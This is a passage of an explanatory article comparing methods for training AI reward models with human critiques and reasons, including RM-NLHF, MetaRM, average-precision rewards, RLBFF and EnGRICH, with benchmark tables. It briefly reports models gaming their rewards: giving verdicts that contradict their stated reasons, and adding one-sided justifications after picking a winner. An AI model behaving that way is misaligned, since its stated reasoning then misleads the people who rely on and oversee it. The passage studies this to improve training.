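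They therefore train a second model, MetaRM, to estimate the reward when there is no human critique. MetaRM reads the question, both answers and the reward model's critique, and outputs a single number. Each training step goes like this:

1. The reward model writes critiques for pairs of both kinds.
2. The matcher scores the critiques that have a human counterpart.
3. MetaRM updates its predictions to fit those scores.
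4. MetaRM estimates the bonus for the other critiques. They earn it only if the verdict is correct.
5. The reward model trains on all the rewards.

MetaRM needs constant updating because the critiques change as the reward model learns. When the researchers trained MetaRM once and froze it, its accuracy gradually fell. The table shows the effect on the average score over seven benchmarks, again with human critiques for half of the pairs.

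| Bonus on pairs without human critiques | Qwen, 7B | Llama, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5 | 61.7 |
| From a frozen MetaRM | 54.9 | 62.7 |
| From an updated MetaRM | 55.5 | 63.6 |

The updated version performed about as well as human critiques on every pair. But all these pairs came from the same collection, which makes prediction easier. The researchers warn that critiques from HelpSteer3 may transfer poorly to groups of people with different preferences.

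MetaRM's task is also harder than the matcher's because it doesn't have the annotator's note about the painkiller dose. It has to predict from the critique and the answers whether a person would have raised that objection. It can learn that people's complaints about errors tend to be specific, but a specific complaint may still be false.

### What RM-NLHF gained

The fairest test compares models that differ only in the bonus. With 7 billion parameters and the full training set, the model without the bonus averaged 61.6% over the seven benchmarks. Adding the bonus raised the score on every benchmark. Wang and colleagues report an average of 64.8% with the bonus, but their seven scores average 63.4%, so the gain is 1.9 points, not 3.2.

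The correction also weakens their conclusion that MetaRM should learn only from HelpSteer3. They based this on the score of 63.3% when MetaRM also learned from verdicts in the other datasets, but the difference from the corrected score of 63.4% is negligible.

The 32-billion-parameter version averaged 73.0%. Two existing reward models, built on the same base model and trained only on verdicts, scored 70.4% and 70.1%. They had different training data, so the bonus may explain only part of the lead. GPT-5 scored 74.6% without special training as a judge.

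The gains were larger when the 7B reward model chose among answers. A language model wrote several solutions to each programming problem in HumanEval+, and the reward model picked one. Tests, rather than a person or language model, determined whether the code was correct. Without selection, 77.1% of solutions passed.

| Solutions to choose from | Picked by the verdict-only model | Picked by RM-NLHF |
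|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.3% | 77.0% |
| 4 | 75.8% | 81.0% |
| 8 | 75.0% | 86.0% |

With more solutions to choose from, the verdict-only model did slightly worse, while RM-NLHF did better. On mathematics problems the difference was much smaller, at 67.6% against 66.0% with eight solutions.

Each reward model was also used to train a chatbot. The RM-NLHF chatbot won 52.3% of comparisons and lost 39.4%, averaged over four language-model judges. Its answers were also shorter, so a preference for longer answers doesn't explain the result.

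In its critiques of the HelpSteer3 test pairs, RM-NLHF used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633 for the verdict-only model. It used words such as "incorrect" and "unusable" more often, while the verdict-only model relied more on "clear" and "comprehensive". The extra scoring added 26% to the 7B model's training time.

### Multiplying the reasons by the verdict

In February 2026, another Alibaba team published a stricter reward in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*. Wang and colleagues turned the annotators' comments in HelpSteer3 into lists of atomic points, as they had for their audit. The model under training lists its own reasons in order of importance and gives a verdict. Its reward is:

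reward = average precision × verdict

The verdict counts as 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. For each reason in the model's list that matches a human one, the average precision calculation takes the share of matches among the reasons up to and including that one. Average precision is the sum of these shares divided by the number of human reasons.

Suppose the annotators gave four reasons. If the model's first and third reasons match, the shares of matching reasons at those ranks are 1/1 and 2/3, and average precision is (1 + 0.67) / 4 = 0.42. If its first and second match, average precision is (1 + 1) / 4 = 0.50. The model therefore scores higher when it lists the matching reasons first.

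This table shows both rewards for a pair with four human reasons, assuming that RM-NLHF's bonus is 1 and that both matchers count the same points.

| Verdict | Model's reasons | RM-NLHF | Average precision × verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Any | 0 | 0 |
| Correct | None match | 1 | 0 |
| Correct | Three, of which the first and third match | 2 | 0.42 |
| Correct | Two, and both match | 2 | 0.50 |
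| Correct | Twelve, of which the first four match | 1 | 1.00 |

The main difference is in the second row, where the verdict is correct but no reason matches. RM-NLHF gives this case half of the maximum reward, while multiplication gives it zero. Suppose every critique of the painkiller pair misses the dose, and half of them pick answer A by luck. RM-NLHF makes those lucky critiques more likely. With multiplication, the model learns nothing from the pair because all the rewards are zero.

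That strictness helps only if the annotators' list of reasons is complete. If they left out a good reason, a model that relies on it gets the same reward as one that reaches the wrong verdict.

The last row shows a gap in the stricter method. Average precision ignores everything after the last match, so eight false complaints at the end of the list don't lower the score. RM-NLHF gives no bonus there because F1 has fallen to 0.5. But RM-NLHF gives the same bonus for two matches out of four as for a perfect list.

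### Results of the stricter reward

Wang and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models with this reward and two more with a reward for the verdict alone, keeping everything else the same.

| | Verdict only | Reasons and verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 14B model, RM-Bench | 83.6 | 86.7 |
| 14B model, JudgeBench | 70.0 | 79.1 |
| 30B model, RM-Bench | 84.9 | 87.1 |
| 30B model, JudgeBench | 75.7 | 82.0 |

The gains on JudgeBench, which tests difficult factual and logical judgments, are large given that only the reward changed. But the benchmark has only a few hundred pairs, so the larger model's 6.3-point gain comes from 20 to 30 verdicts. That model improved most on code, from 76.2 to 95.2, while its mathematics score stayed at 82.1. HelpSteer3 includes many human comments on code, which may explain why code improved most.

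The researchers then used each 30B reward model to train a chatbot. On the creative-writing part of Arena Hard v2, the chatbot trained with the verdict-only reward model scored 62.0 and the other scored 69.1, a gap well outside the margins of error of about 2 points. On the hard prompts, they scored 19.1 and 21.2, with overlapping margins.

Training on verdicts alone also made the model's reasons worse. On HelpSteer3, rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21, whereas it rose to 0.37 when the reward also covered reasons. Both models earned almost the same reward for their verdicts during training, so a developer who tracked only correct verdicts would have missed the decline.

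The rise to 0.37 is less surprising than the fall, because the model was trained and tested on different points from the same dataset, HelpSteer3, and GPT-5 had extracted both sets in the same way. Outside the training data, the stricter reward mostly prevented a loss. On creative writing, with different annotators, it raised consistency only from 0.24 to 0.25, while verdict-only training lowered it to 0.17.

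DeepSeek-R1 classified the faults in the models' reasons. The most striking change was in reasons that praise one answer without comparing it with the other. These made up 18% of reasons before training and 62% after verdict-only training, but almost disappeared when training also scored the reasons. One-sided praise may well be a sign that a model picks a winner first and justifies it later.

### What happens when only the reasons count

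Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding the model for its reasons without checking its verdict. The model then gave verdicts that contradicted its reasons. For example, it could be rewarded for listing the fault in the painkiller answer and still choose that answer as the better one.

In a milder version of this test in RM-NLHF, a critique could earn the bonus even if the verdict was wrong, while a correct verdict still earned its own reward. The average score fell from 63.4% to 62.8%, and the match with human critiques stopped improving later in training. The verdict therefore has to stay in the reward, although loosening the link between the critique bonus and the verdict did only modest harm.

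### A rerun by a rival team

Both teams tested their own methods. Li and colleagues reran them while developing *EnGRICH*, using 60,000 comparisons, 12,000 of which had human critiques. The table gives the average over seven benchmarks.

| Reward | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Verdict only | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| Average precision × verdict | 65.9 | 66.6 |
| RM-NLHF | 66.3 | 67.2 |

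Neither method clearly beat the verdict-only reward, and the same was true when the Gemma reward models were used to train a small chatbot. On Arena Hard's creative-writing prompts, the chatbot scored 19.2 with the verdict-only reward, 18.9 with the stricter reward and 19.7 with RM-NLHF. The seven-point advantage from the original study did not reappear.

This may not be a failed replication. Li and colleagues were promoting a competing method and had less incentive to tune the others. They also used smaller models than those on which the stricter reward had done well. That reward requires human reasons, so its model was trained on only 12,000 pairs, while the verdict-only model was trained on all 60,000. It matched the verdict-only score on Qwen3-4B with a fifth of the data, which could even be a good result. Training a verdict-only model on the same 12,000 pairs would show whether it is.

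Still, the rerun makes the original gains look less dependable. They may require larger models or human reasons for most of the training data.

### Turning feedback into yes-or-no principles

Matching whole critiques is difficult because people word the same objection in many ways. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *RLBFF* (reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback) by reducing each comment to a principle that an answer either meets or doesn't. For example, a language model could extract "accuracy of information: no" from "B's daily maximum looks wrong".

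The researchers started from the paragraphs that HelpSteer3's annotators had written about each answer:

1. DeepSeek-V3 listed the principles in each paragraph, quoted the words that supported them, and marked each as met, partly met or not met.
2. A program removed principles whose quotation didn't appear in the paragraph, even approximately.
3. The researchers dropped "helpfulness", which is too general, and every principle that was only partly met.
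4. They kept a principle only if all the other annotators of that answer had raised a similar one.

Most of the filtering happened in the last step. About 100,000 of the original 1.2 million principles remained, and merging those with the same meaning left roughly 33,000. Three volunteers checked a sample of 126, and their majority judgment agreed with the extraction in 88.9% of cases.

Requiring agreement filters out one annotator's whims along with anything only one annotator noticed. If only one of three annotators spots the wrong painkiller dose, the filter discards that objection. On these benchmarks, though, a looser filter that kept nearly three times as many principles produced a slightly worse reward model.

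The reward model reads a question, one answer and a principle, and predicts "Yes" or "No". The answer's score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "Yes" to the probability of "No". At 80% "Yes" and 20% "No", the score is ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39. The model scores each answer separately, so the order of two answers can't affect the result. Order can seriously affect models that compare answers side by side. One of these, RewardAnything, was right on 77.1% of JudgeBench pairs when the better answer came first and 65.1% when it came second.

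For testing, the researchers gave the model a principle that suited each part of the benchmark. They also tried a single principle throughout.

| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, trained on the same questions and answers | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| Trained and tested on helpfulness only | 79.9 | 71.4 |
| Trained on many principles, tested on accuracy only | 81.9 | 70.9 |
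| Trained on many principles, tested on one chosen for each part | 83.6 | 76.3 |

The full gain over Bradley–Terry on JudgeBench is 7.4 points, but 5.4 of those depend on someone choosing the right principle for each part of the test. That choice is easy for a developer who wants to score answers for clarity or safety. When users ask many kinds of questions, however, a person or a system has to choose the principle for each one.

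The method helps most when the wrong answer looks more polished than the right one. On RM-Bench's hard pairs, where this is the case, the Bradley–Terry model scored 64.2 and the model with chosen principles scored 80.5. On the easy pairs, where style favours the right answer, the Bradley–Terry model scored higher, at 89.2 to 85.5.

Wang and colleagues also trained a generative version that reasons before it answers. It scored higher than the simpler version on RM-Bench (86.2) and JudgeBench (81.4), but lower (83.8 against 91.6) on PrincipleBench, which the researchers built from human judgments of qualities such as clarity and repetition. They suspect that models trained to reason about mathematics and code give too much weight to correctness. Training a chatbot with the generative version raised its Arena Hard v2 score from 44.0 to 55.6, while training with the Bradley–Terry model raised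 it only to 47.5. The two reward models differ in both data format and type, so the gap in scores can't be attributed to the principles alone.

### Reasons written by language models

Human reasons are expensive, and a language model can write thousands of them overnight. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RationalRewards*, used this approach for reward models that judge generated images. They had about 80,000 human verdicts and no human reasons. Their method has three steps:

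1. A large "teacher" model sees both images and the human verdict, and explains the verdict.
2. The teacher sees the images again with its explanation but without the verdict. If it can't recover the verdict, the researchers discard the explanation. About 72% passed.
3. A smaller model learns to write the remaining explanations and give the verdict without any hint.

They compared this with a model of the same size that learned from the teacher without the human verdicts or the filter. On one test of edited images, the full method was right 80.1% of the time and the comparison model 62.8%. On a test of images generated from text, they were right 64.2% and 57.4% of the time, respectively.

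These results show that human verdicts, together with the filter, make a teacher's explanations much more useful. They don't show how much the explanations add to the verdicts, because both models learned from explanations. Testing that would require a third model trained only on the same verdicts. In addition, the study is about images, whose visible faults differ from the faults in a chatbot's answer.

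The filter checks whether an explanation leads to the recorded verdict, not whether it is true. If an annotator had mistakenly marked the dangerous painkiller answer as better, the teacher would have to produce a reason to prefer it, and "B is more direct" might well pass the filter. People in Wu's experiment similarly defended answers they had rejected.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* divides the work differently: people verify a limited set of labels, and language models extend them to a much larger set. Its reward models learned from labels, so their strong results are better evidence that language models can help produce labels than that they can help produce reasons.

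Wang and colleagues argue in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* that language models can't yet replace people here, since even the best model recovered only about 40% of the human reasons. Without a human baseline, that figure isn't enough to establish their claim. The 49-critique check is more direct evidence for human reasons, because all three judges did much better when they could compare a critique with a human one.

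*EnGRICH* combines the two sources. Li and colleagues use their 12,000 human critiques to train a helper model that lists the points a good critique should cover. It then writes such lists for the 48,000 pairs without human critiques. A second helper marks each point as matched, missing or misstated in the reward model's critique, and the score is:

score = 2 × matched / (2 × matched + missing + 2 × misstated)

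If the critique matches two points and leaves out the other two, the score is 4/6, or 0.67. If it gets the other two wrong instead, the score falls to 4/8, or 0.50. As in RM-NLHF, the score adds to the reward only when the verdict is correct.

When the reward model gets the verdict wrong in every attempt at a pair, it receives the list and the marks for one of those attempts, but not the right verdict, and tries again. A successful revision replaces the failed attempt, so the model can learn from pairs it would otherwise learn nothing from.

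The method averaged 69.2% on Qwen3-4B and 70.3% on Gemma3-12B, about three points above the verdict-only reward in both cases. The partial versions on Gemma show where the gain came from:

| Version | Average over seven benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Full method | 70.3 |
| Without second attempts | 69.3 |
| Without the score in the reward | 68.2 |
| Score and second attempts only on pairs with human critiques | 67.4 |
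| List-writing model frozen after learning from human critiques | 66.7 |
| Verdict-only reward | 67.4 |

The method did no better than the verdict-only reward when it was applied only to the pairs with human critiques. Adding machine-written lists for the other pairs improved results, but only when the model writing the lists kept training. That model was rewarded when critiques with correct verdicts scored higher on its lists than critiques with wrong ones. A frozen version, trained only on human critiques, did slightly worse than using no reasons at all.

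Human critiques still helped, and results improved as their number rose from none to 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000, with the same 60,000 verdicts each time. A developer with a limited budget could therefore start with a few thousand careful reasons, let a model extend them, and keep checking the extended ones against human verdicts. That check can't catch a wrong verdict, so someone still has to check facts such as the painkiller dose.
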